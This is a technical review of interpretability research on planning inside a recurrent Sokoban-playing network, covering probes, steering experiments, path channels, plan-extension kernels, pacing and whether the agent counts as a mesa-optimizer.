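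The Sokoban result is more suggestive of look-ahead, because a careless push can make a level unsolvable many moves later. When it plays without search, Hamrick's agent chooses each step with a single pass through a small network. The network's representation function has only ten convolutional layers that pass information between neighbouring squares. The agent's dynamics function has the DRC design, but it does not run when the policy plays alone. Solving 85% of levels this way may involve some look-ahead, or it may require only good rules for the next push, since the network sees the new board after every step.

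To settle the question, researchers would need to experiment on MuZero's activations, as they did on Leela's. Sandmann and colleagues review earlier studies of look-ahead and planning in chess and Sokoban networks but list none in MuZero. The MuZero studies described here examine its model or its scores.

MuZero's chess network would suit such an experiment because its hidden state keeps the 8 × 8 layout of the board. An experimenter could patch the activations at the square where a future move lands, as Jenner's team did, and measure the effect on the policy's first choice with the search program switched off. A probe alone would be weaker evidence than it was for Leela. MuZero's hidden state must hold the information the dynamics function needs to predict later policies, so a probe might find a future move that does not affect the current choice.

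## The plan inside a Sokoban agent trained without search

Researchers have run this kind of experiment on the DRC agent, a Sokoban player trained without search, and found that it plans routes for the boxes, revises those plans and acts on them.

### Why one push can lose a level

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 × 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner can't be moved again.

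Other fatal mistakes are harder to see. Bush and colleagues built test levels around a corridor with a single entrance. One target is on the entrance square, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto the entrance target. That push earns an immediate reward, but the box then blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the box at the far end. To solve the level, the agent has to push the first box out of the way and enter the corridor.

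Guez and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for completing the level and −0.01 for each step. They generated a large collection of levels, now called Boxoban, and trained the agent on 900,000 of them. For a "medium" set, they kept only levels that a small trained network failed to solve in ten attempts. They used a stronger network to help select a "hard" set.

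### Three layers, run three times per step

The DRC agent consists mainly of convolutional LSTM layers. Each layer has a memory, called its cell state, with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The layer updates each square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares, and learned gates control what it keeps and what it overwrites. The version that researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs all of them three times before each step in the game. Each run is a tick:

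*s*<sub>t,0</sub> = *s*<sub>t−1</sub>

*s*<sub>t,n</sub> = *f*(*i*<sub>t</sub>, *s*<sub>t,n−1</sub>) for *n* = 1, 2, 3

Here *i*<sub>t</sub> is the encoded board at step *t*, and *s* contains the memories and outputs of all three layers. After the third tick, the network produces a policy and a value. It keeps *s* for the next step, so it can continue an unfinished computation. The top layer feeds back into the bottom one, and every square receives a summary of the whole board. But no part of the design represents a search tree or simulates a future board.

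Training changes the weights in proportion to

(*g*<sub>t</sub> − *v*<sub>t</sub>) ∇ ln π(*a*<sub>t</sub>)

where π(*a*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the policy gave to the chosen action, *g*<sub>t</sub> is an estimate of the total reward that followed, and *v*<sub>t</sub> is the reward that the network predicted. If an action turns out better than predicted, the update makes it more likely.

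### Early signs in the agent's behaviour

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels from the unfiltered set. A large ResNet, which has no memory between steps, solved 96%. Networks with a built-in planning procedure did worse. I2A, for example, which predicts future boards with a learned model, solved 84%. DRC(3,3) lost only 3.5% of its performance when levels had seven boxes instead of four, whereas I2A's developers had reported a loss of 34%.

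Guez and colleagues then tested whether extra computation before the first move improved the agent's play. They made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave the network three more ticks per step on an unchanged board. Across five networks, this improved performance on medium levels by about 5%. A simpler LSTM without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on a DRC(3,3) network that they had trained for two billion steps. The network solved 81.3% of 50,000 medium levels with six thinking steps and 76.6% with none, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the original networks. With more than six steps, the success rate levelled off or fell slightly, according to *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary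 by their organisation, FAR.AI. Extra steps can also do harm. Adding six let the network solve another 6.9% of all levels, but made it fail 2.2% that it had solved without them.

In the levels that the network solved only with extra steps, it placed the first three boxes later than it did without those steps. The LessWrong version of *Pacing Outside the Box* describes the network as "greedy by default". Without the extra steps, it tends to push boxes onto the nearest targets before it has a plan for the rest.

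DRC(3,3) solved 42.8% of hard levels and the ResNet solved 26.2%. But Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that versions of the two networks that did equally well on unfiltered levels also did about equally well on harder ones. Solving hard levels is therefore not evidence of recurrent planning in particular.

### Reading a plan from each square

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. What happens on a square in Sokoban depends on its neighbours, so they guessed that the agent would store its plan square by square. They looked for two facts about each square:

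- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode ended. In the corridor level, the label on the first box's square shows whether the agent will push the box onto the entrance target or out of the way.

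For each value *k*, the probe computes the score *w*<sub>k</sub> · *g*, where *g* is the list of 32 cell-state numbers on the square and *w*<sub>k</sub> is a learned list of the same length. A larger version reads a 3 × 3 patch of squares. The baseline probes read the same squares of the raw board.

The correct label for most squares is "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). *P* is the share of the probe's answers for a value that are correct, and *R* is the share of the true cases that it finds. Averaging their scores over the five values gives these results:

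| What the probe reads | Agent direction | Box direction |
|---|---|---|
| One square, layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| One square, layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| One square, layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 3 × 3 squares, layer 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 3 × 3 squares of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline was bound to do badly because its only input is what the square contains, such as empty floor. Even the 3 × 3 baseline lacks information about the rest of the board, which the agent's activations can include. A copy of the agent with random weights, like the one Jenner's team used for Leela, would have been a stricter test. Still, it is striking that 32 numbers on one square are enough to predict which way a box will leave it.

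The plan seems to be organized by location rather than by time. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes took a layer's entire cell state as input and had 10,240 parameters, but they did only slightly better than the baseline.

### Plans that grow and change

Applying the probe to every square at once produces a map of arrows. In many levels, some arrows extend forward from the boxes over successive ticks, while others extend backward from the targets until the two routes meet. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from both the start and the goal, except that the network can extend many routes in the same tick.

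The agent also revises its routes. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the agent off from another box. Within two steps, the map showed a longer route instead. In another level, the map showed two boxes going to the same target, although one of them could reach only that target. By the fifth tick, it showed the other box going to a different target.

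The researchers also changed levels after the agent had started. When they built a wall across a planned route, the agent found a detour in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of five. In levels with no agent on the board, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, though in some levels these routes later disappeared.

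The revisions are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but the researchers chose the examples and designed most of the levels to make the plans easy to see. The maps also don't show why a route disappears. The agent might predict that the route fails, or a local rule might remove arrows that lead to a dead end.

The corridor levels give stronger evidence, because Bush and colleagues could vary how far the agent had to plan. They used 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and counted the thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of them:

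| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each extra step let the agent handle about four more squares. In the maps for the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far box. When the path reached the entrance, the plan for the first box changed, and the agent pushed that box out of the way.

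The delay probably includes time needed to trace the route, not just time for information to cross the board. A 14-square corridor has to bend to fit into an 8 × 8 area, so its ends are at most seven squares apart in any direction. The network's nine layer updates per step could carry a signal that far.

### Steering the agent onto another route

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They added a probe's learned direction to the cell state of a square:

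*g*′ = *g* + *w*<sub>k</sub>

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the "never" direction to the squares of the short route and marked the start of the long one with an arrow. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

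| Layer edited | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, random | Long push, trained probe | Long push, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between sets. The trained and random directions differed most clearly in layer 3, where the trained ones redirected the box in 80.6% of levels and the random ones in 4.1%.

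Much of the effect comes from blocking the short route. When the researchers left out the "never" directions, the intervention worked less often, especially for the agent's own path. But they marked only one square of the long route, so the agent had to plan the rest itself. The maps show it forming a complete plan along the new route.

To test whether edits could also improve the agent's play, the researchers took 200 corridor levels that it never solved without thinking time. They added an arrow on the entrance square, as if the backward path had already reached it, and the agent could then solve levels that it otherwise failed. Marking the first box's square with a push that would move the box out of the way also worked, except in layer 2. The edits had much the same effect as extra thinking time. Damage to the network is an unlikely cause of this improvement, though it could explain a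 worse choice of route.

### When the plans appear in training

If the agent uses its thinking time to improve these plans, the plans and the benefit of extra time should develop together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them.

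The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. Versions whose plans improved more during the thinking steps also solved more additional levels. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the steering results.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues followed their own network for much longer. The benefit of thinking time was large by 70 million steps, then kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They suggest the network developed better heuristics for the easier levels and so needed less extra time on them.

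### Box moves 50 steps ahead

A later version of the study by Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied similar probes to their network. The probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution in the unfiltered training set is 30 steps long, so the network can represent pushes near the end of a fairly long solution.

They also tested the plan's effect in 24,000 positions from standard levels rather than specially built ones. Changing the planned box directions affected the agent's behaviour much more than changing the agent's own planned path. This fits Bush and colleagues' observation that the box routes contained fewer mistakes and that the agent seemed to add its own movements afterwards.

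The agent can change its plan partway through a level. In one nearly empty level, the researchers imposed a roundabout route for a box during the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent worked out a shorter route and took it.

The researchers found no separate score for each candidate plan of the kind Monte Carlo tree search computes. A probe on the whole board could predict the network's value estimate almost perfectly, probably by counting the squares that the agent would step on. But when they probed single squares, they found no sign that the network assigned values to different plans. The evidence that it evaluates plans therefore comes from the plans it revised. Taufeeque and colleagues later examined how the same network's weights build its plans.

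### Walking in circles to gain time

Sometimes the agent walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues penalize the agent 0.1 for each step, so this seems wasteful. They found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. They attribute the cycles to "pacing", in which the agent moves harmlessly while the network works on its plan.

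If so, standing still should work as well as cycling. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. The researchers also made the agent stand still when it was about to start a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed exactly the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

Plans were also less complete when a cycle began. On hard levels, the F1 score for box directions was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. Worse plans have more room to improve, which may explain part of this difference.

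Pacing can be worthwhile under the rewards used in training. A cycle of four steps reduces the total reward by 0.4, while completing a level adds 10. Ignoring other effects, the cycle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of completing the level by more than about four percentage points.

The researchers tested whether training rewards the delay itself by training new versions of the agent that could choose to wait. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, but the penalty for waiting was as little as 0.05 in some versions. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, while the total number of steps spent waiting or circling stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the cycles are a learned way to delay.

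The agent's cycles don't show that it represents a need for more time. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle did poorly, with an F1 score of 31%. Some cycles may happen just because the plan hasn't settled. For example, in a level with two equally good paths, the agent went right for three steps, came back and went left.

### Larger levels

The layers of the DRC network can process a board of any size, but the part that turns their output into an action accepts only the size used in training. Without retraining the recurrent layers, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced this part with simple probes that read the next action from each square, and combined the results into a single action.

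On a collection of levels made by people, the modified agent solved 221 of the 486 that fitted within the original 10 × 10 board, including the outer walls. It solved 38 of the 203 that were larger in one dimension and 64 of the 484 that were larger in both. Some of the levels it solved had three to four times the area of those in training, and one needed 128 thinking steps.

A plan built from local routes should transfer in this way, unlike stored solutions to whole levels. However, the agent failed most of the larger levels. On a series of long zigzag paths, it solved every level up to 15 × 15 squares and none beyond that, no matter how many thinking steps it had. The original agent also has some simple failures. In one small level, it keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target, a conflict it resolves in the examples of Bush and colleagues.

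### How much depends on the game and the architecture

The DRC agent meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. It represents future actions, revises plans that would fail, and changes its behaviour when an experimenter changes the plan. The evidence that it evaluates its plans is the weakest of the three. The agent learned only from reward, so a network can learn to plan without search results as training targets.

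Sokoban and the DRC design suit each other unusually well. The network has a separate memory for each square, where it can store part of a route, and its layers pass information between neighbouring squares, which is also how boxes move. The boxes and targets are obvious start and end points for a route. The player has no opponent, so a plan doesn't have to allow for different replies, as it does in chess. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

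The researchers found similar signs in other networks. A DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per step solved 94.2% of new unfiltered levels, and solved 5.3% more medium levels when given five thinking steps. An agent with one layer and nine ticks per step solved 84.9% of the unfiltered levels and gained only 0.8% on the medium levels. The researchers could read plans from both agents with probes and steer them with edits. They also report preliminary evidence from a simplified Pac-Man, but that game is also played on a grid.

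The most relevant comparison with Leela is a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, which Bush and colleagues trained on Sokoban in the same way. It has no memory and chooses each action in a single forward pass. Probes for box directions improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's path improved until about the sixteenth. In one level, the plan in the early blocks sent two boxes to the same target, but in later blocks one of them went elsewhere. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a network can form and revise a plan across its layers without being recurrent or trained with search.

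## How the Sokoban agent builds, prunes and chooses its plans

Probes show that the Sokoban agent has a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Interpreting learned search* by examining the weights of the DRC(3,3) network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained. They found that the network extends routes from both the boxes and the targets and erases routes that run into walls, while stronger routes suppress weaker ones. They later retitled the paper after its two central findings, path channels and plan-extension kernels.

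### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers outputs 32 numbers for every square. One of these numbers, taken across the whole board, is a channel, so the network has 96 channels. In a path channel, a high value on a square means that a box on that square will be pushed in the channel's direction. For example, channel 17 of the middle layer represents pushes down. If it is active on a box's square and on the two squares below, the network plans to push the box down three times. (Some channels, including this one, use negative numbers for planned moves. Below, "positive" means "planned" in every channel.)

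The researchers inspected every channel and sorted them into groups:

| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Future steps of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next step | 8 |
| Entity | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
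| No label | Unclear | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's values from the current board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual values was 66%, compared with 21% when they used only the current board. Adding the later moves also raised the correlation for the unlabelled channels, from 16% to 40%, so the path channels probably don't hold all the information about the plan.

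The network uses short-term and long-term channels to plan for two boxes crossing the same square in different directions, which one channel per direction could not do. Short-term channels predict pushes within the next ten steps well, and long-term channels predict later ones, up to 50 steps ahead. If the first box must move right and the second down, a short-term channel holds the push to the right while a long-term channel holds the push down. The short-term "right" channel also inhibits the short-term "down" channel on that square. Once the first box has moved, the inhibition ends and the push down passes into the short-term channel.

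### Removing and editing the plan

If the path channels store the plan, the network should play much worse when it can't carry their contents from one step to the next. The researchers tested this on medium-difficulty levels. At each step, they replaced the values in a group of channels with those the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still respond to the recent board, but they lost anything the network had worked out earlier.

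| Channels that lost their memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 randomly chosen path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row shows that the difference does not come simply from disabling more channels. The other channels still matter somewhat, and the researchers suspect that some of the unlabelled ones hold heuristics that help on harder levels.

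They then edited the channels directly in 10,000 positions to make the agent take an action it would not otherwise have chosen. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had run the same test with the directions their probes had learned.

| What the researchers edited | Success through channels | Success through earlier probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% | not reported |
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
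| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The advantage over the probes is large for agent movement, but for box movement it is small compared with the errors of 2.1 and 2.5 points on the two figures. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so adding a probe's direction partly changes numbers that have no effect on the action. Agent-movement edits still fail often because the edited channels control the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was pushing one.

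The network turns its plan into an action fairly directly. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it, so one set of weights copies the box-down route into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels also find a route from the agent to the box. Four next-action channels, one for each direction, then isolate the move on the agent's square, and four more spread it across the whole board, where the final part of the network reads it. Editing either set of four channels changed the action in about 99% of cases.

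### How a route grows

Each layer updates its channels through several gates. The input gate, for example, is

*i* = tanh(*W*<sub>e</sub> ∗ *e* + *W*<sub>1</sub> ∗ *h*<sub>below</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub> ∗ *h*<sub>prev</sub> + *b*)

Here *e* is the encoded board, *h*<sub>below</sub> is the output of the layer below, *h*<sub>prev</sub> is the layer's own output from the previous tick, and *b* is a learned constant. The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, around every square. The gates *j*, *f* and *o* have the same form with their own weights, except that *j* and *f* use a sigmoid function in place of tanh. The layer then computes its new memory *c* and its new output *h*:

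*c* = *f* × *c*<sub>prev</sub> + *i* × *j*

*h* = *o* × tanh(*c*)

The plan passes from tick to tick mainly through the outputs. Replacing the memory *c* with its average value at the start of each step reduced the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to the outputs reduced it to zero.

The weights *W*<sub>e</sub> start the routes by detecting the boxes, the targets and the agent and placing short route segments beside them. The weights *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> include the plan-extension kernels, which lengthen these segments. In a box-down channel, a forward kernel gives a large weight to the square above. If the network plans to push a box down from one square, this kernel activates the same channel on the next square down, where the box will arrive. A backward kernel gives a large weight to the square below, so a planned push down onto a target activates the square above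 it, where the box would have to come from.

Other kernels connect channels for different directions and let a route turn. Their weights are much smaller than those of the straight kernels, so a route usually continues straight until signals for targets or obstacles stop it by adding values of the opposite sign. As the agent and the boxes move, similar signals delete the completed parts of the plan.

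This description fits the average kernel better than it fits individual kernels. When the kernels are averaged over the box-movement channels, the largest weights lie along the direction of movement and the rest are close to zero. But most individual box-down kernels do not show this pattern clearly. Many irregular kernels therefore work together to extend a route.

### How a dead end disappears

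The plan-extension kernels have both negative and positive values, which lets the network abandon a route. Taufeeque and colleagues show this in a 20 × 20 level where a route growing backward from the target reaches a junction. It can continue upward, as part of a push down, or turn left, as part of a push to the right. It continues upward because the straight kernels are stronger. When it meets a wall, it turns, moving into a channel for pushes to the right, and then meets a second wall.

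At the second wall, the gate *o* becomes strongly negative. This gate multiplies the layer's output, so the "right" channel becomes negative there too. The kernels then carry the negative value back along the route towards the junction, cancelling the positive values that had marked it. As the signal for the push down weakens at the junction, the network switches to the other branch and finds a valid route.

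To test whether the negative value causes this, the researchers replaced it with a positive value of the same size. The network then kept the bad route, and its plan ran straight through the wall. This evidence is more specific than the probe maps of Bush and colleagues, which showed routes disappearing but not why. Here, a local signal that the way is blocked removes the route, so the network does not have to imagine pushing the box to the wall and then judge the resulting board.

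### Two equally good routes

Suppose a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down. The network has to choose one, because a plan that combines half of each might not reach the target.

In the researchers' example, both routes are visible by the second tick of the first step. The "down" and "right" channels have similar values on the box's square, and the plan-extension kernels lengthen both routes at once. By the third tick of the second step, the "down" channel has the higher value on the box's square, and the "right" channel's value has fallen.

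This happens because the short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another. On average, the weights add to a channel's own value and subtract the values of the others. Let *D* and *R* be the values of "down" and "right", and ignore the gates and all other inputs:

*D*<sub>next</sub> = *sD* − *wR*

*R*<sub>next</sub> = *sR* − *wD*

By the end of training, the average self-connection *s* is about 0.5 and the average inhibition *w* is about 0.2. Each update then multiplies the difference between *D* and *R* by 0.7 and their sum by 0.3, so the difference more than doubles relative to the sum. If *D* starts at 0.52 and *R* at 0.48, *R* falls below zero after four updates while *D* is still positive. In the real network, other inputs keep the chosen route from fading, but a small initial lead is still enough to eliminate the other route, so the researchers call the mechanism winner-takes-all.

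If *w* is zero, both values shrink at the same rate and neither dominates. The team produced this in the network by setting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active.

The intact network chooses "down" over "right" because the self-connection for "down" is slightly stronger. This bias does no harm when the routes are equally good. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, so the network can still represent a later push in another direction.

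### Larger levels and other training runs

The way the network builds routes may explain why it fails on large levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that it could not solve zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it also failed when they enlarged the level with the dead end from 20 × 20 to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. In the 40 × 40 version, the values in the path channels faded as a route grew, so it could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on small boards, where signals did not have to travel further.

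The researchers multiplied *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> in the memory update by a constant, without retraining. The network then solved the 40 × 40 level and zigzags up to 25 × 25. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives 1.2 and shows a network scaled by 1.4 stuck in a loop, unable to backtrack. Larger weights let a route extend further but also make a wrong route harder to erase. The researchers also tried scaling all the network's weights, or a subset such as the path-channel kernels, but this worked less well. The result still supports their explanation of the failure, because after scaling, the values in the box-movement channels lasted longer and routes could extend further.

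They also looked for the same structures in networks from four other training runs, using an automatic method that labelled channels by how well they predicted future moves. It found 21 to 31 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each of the five networks, including both short-term and long-term ones. Compared with the manual labels on the original network, the method had an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels. The averaged plan-extension kernels had the same forward and backward pattern in every network, and most networks also showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The algorithm is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, but all five networks have the same architecture and learned the same game.

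The winner-takes-all pattern appears early. The team measured it by comparing the self-connections with the connections between directions:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

This measure reaches 1 when channels reinforce themselves and inhibit one another, which happened after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. The measure then depends only on the signs of the weights, and their size kept growing. Still, the pattern was in place well before 70 million steps, by which point Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found that extra thinking time gave a large benefit.

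### How the procedure differs from tree search

Both AlphaZero's search and the Sokoban network develop several possibilities and discard the worse ones, but they do so very differently.

| | AlphaZero's tree search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| What it extends | Sequences of whole-board positions | Routes for separate boxes, stored square by square |
| Where it starts | The current position | Boxes and targets |
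| How it grows | One path per simulation | All routes at once, on every tick |
| How it evaluates | A value for each new position, averaged back up the tree | Positive and negative values that spread along routes |
| How it chooses | The most visited move | The strongest direction on each square |

The agent builds a route from both the box and the target. If the two halves grow at the same speed, they meet in about half the time one half alone would need to cover the whole distance. Each of the three layers keeps its own version of the plan and passes it on, so a route can grow several times per tick.

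The split between planning across layers and planning across game steps may vary with a network's design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) reports probes of other recurrent Sokoban networks. A four-layer network started with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the following steps and solved almost the same share of levels.

The main limitation of this local procedure is that the network never represents a whole future board. A tree search evaluates the position after each push, including whether the pushed box now blocks another. The Sokoban network finds each box's route separately, so a route can be free of obstacles and still be a mistake, like the push in Bush's corridor levels that seals off the far box. Coordinating the routes is often the hard part of Sokoban, and the account explains this less well than it explains how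 the network finds them. The agent handles some conflicts between boxes, and the long-term channels help it put moves in order, but the account does not explain how it detects these conflicts or decides when to switch boxes, which it sometimes does partway through a route to save steps.

The two-way growth of routes is also difficult to discover, at least for AI systems. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the main question studied by Bush and colleagues, but withheld the answers. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings in Bush and colleagues' paper. They did best at decoding plans with probes and did not find that the network plans in both directions. Their successes are only weak independent confirmation, since the original paper was already public and may have been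 in the agents' training data.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents, so good play alone cannot show that the Sokoban agent is one. FAR.AI's *Pacing Outside the Box* had already called the agent a mesa-optimizer based on its behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues repeat the claim with evidence from its weights, and conclude that they have shown agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

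They base this on two parts of the mechanism. The plan-extension kernels act as a transition model, because they encode where a box will be after each push. The values in the path channels act as a value function, because targets make them positive, obstacles make them negative, and the network uses their strength to choose between directions.

This value function differs from the reward used in training. The agent loses 0.1 for every step, so a value function that matched the reward would rate a route 1.0 lower if it took ten more steps, a difference equal to the reward for placing a box. The path channels don't seem to include such a penalty. The network usually chooses shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and can then suppress competing routes. The researchers used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They consider the difference between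 the value function and the reward harmless, but it shows that a network can learn to act as if it had a preference without representing that preference as a value. The fading of long routes complicates this slightly because it also favours short ones, though the researchers treat it as a limit on how far the network can plan.

A reader commenting on *Pacing Outside the Box* asked whether the network used its extra time to search, or only to extract more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence could. The later work answers much of this objection by showing that the network extends, prunes and selects routes during the extra ticks, and that changing the relevant kernels alters those operations in the expected way. The operations are still convolutions on the current board, but this is compatible with search because the features they compute are routes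 that the agent has not yet taken.

A harder problem for the claim is that Hubinger's definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and the network may not have one. In a typical search program, the objective is separate from the plans, so the program can use it to score any complete plan. In the Sokoban network, the same number represents both whether a move is in the plan and how strongly the network favours it. That number may be high because the route leads to a target, because the kernel for going straight is stronger than the one for turning, or because "down" has a stronger self-connection than "right". The network also chooses between directions square by square, and the earlier probes found no separate score for each plan. Slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square can change which plan the network chooses, for reasons unrelated to which plan is best.

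The researchers' wording varies. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the agent a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, but credit it only with "sort of a value function". The 2026 abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues refers to "part of a learned transition model" and a "planning-like algorithm". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the network searches among possible routes, but it is less clear that it scores them against an objective.

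One could test this by editing the entity channels to mark an ordinary floor square as a target. If the agent then planned routes to that square and pushed boxes there, around any obstacles, that would show that the network represents its goal and can plan towards it wherever it is placed. It would not show whether the network compares complete plans by how well they achieve that goal.
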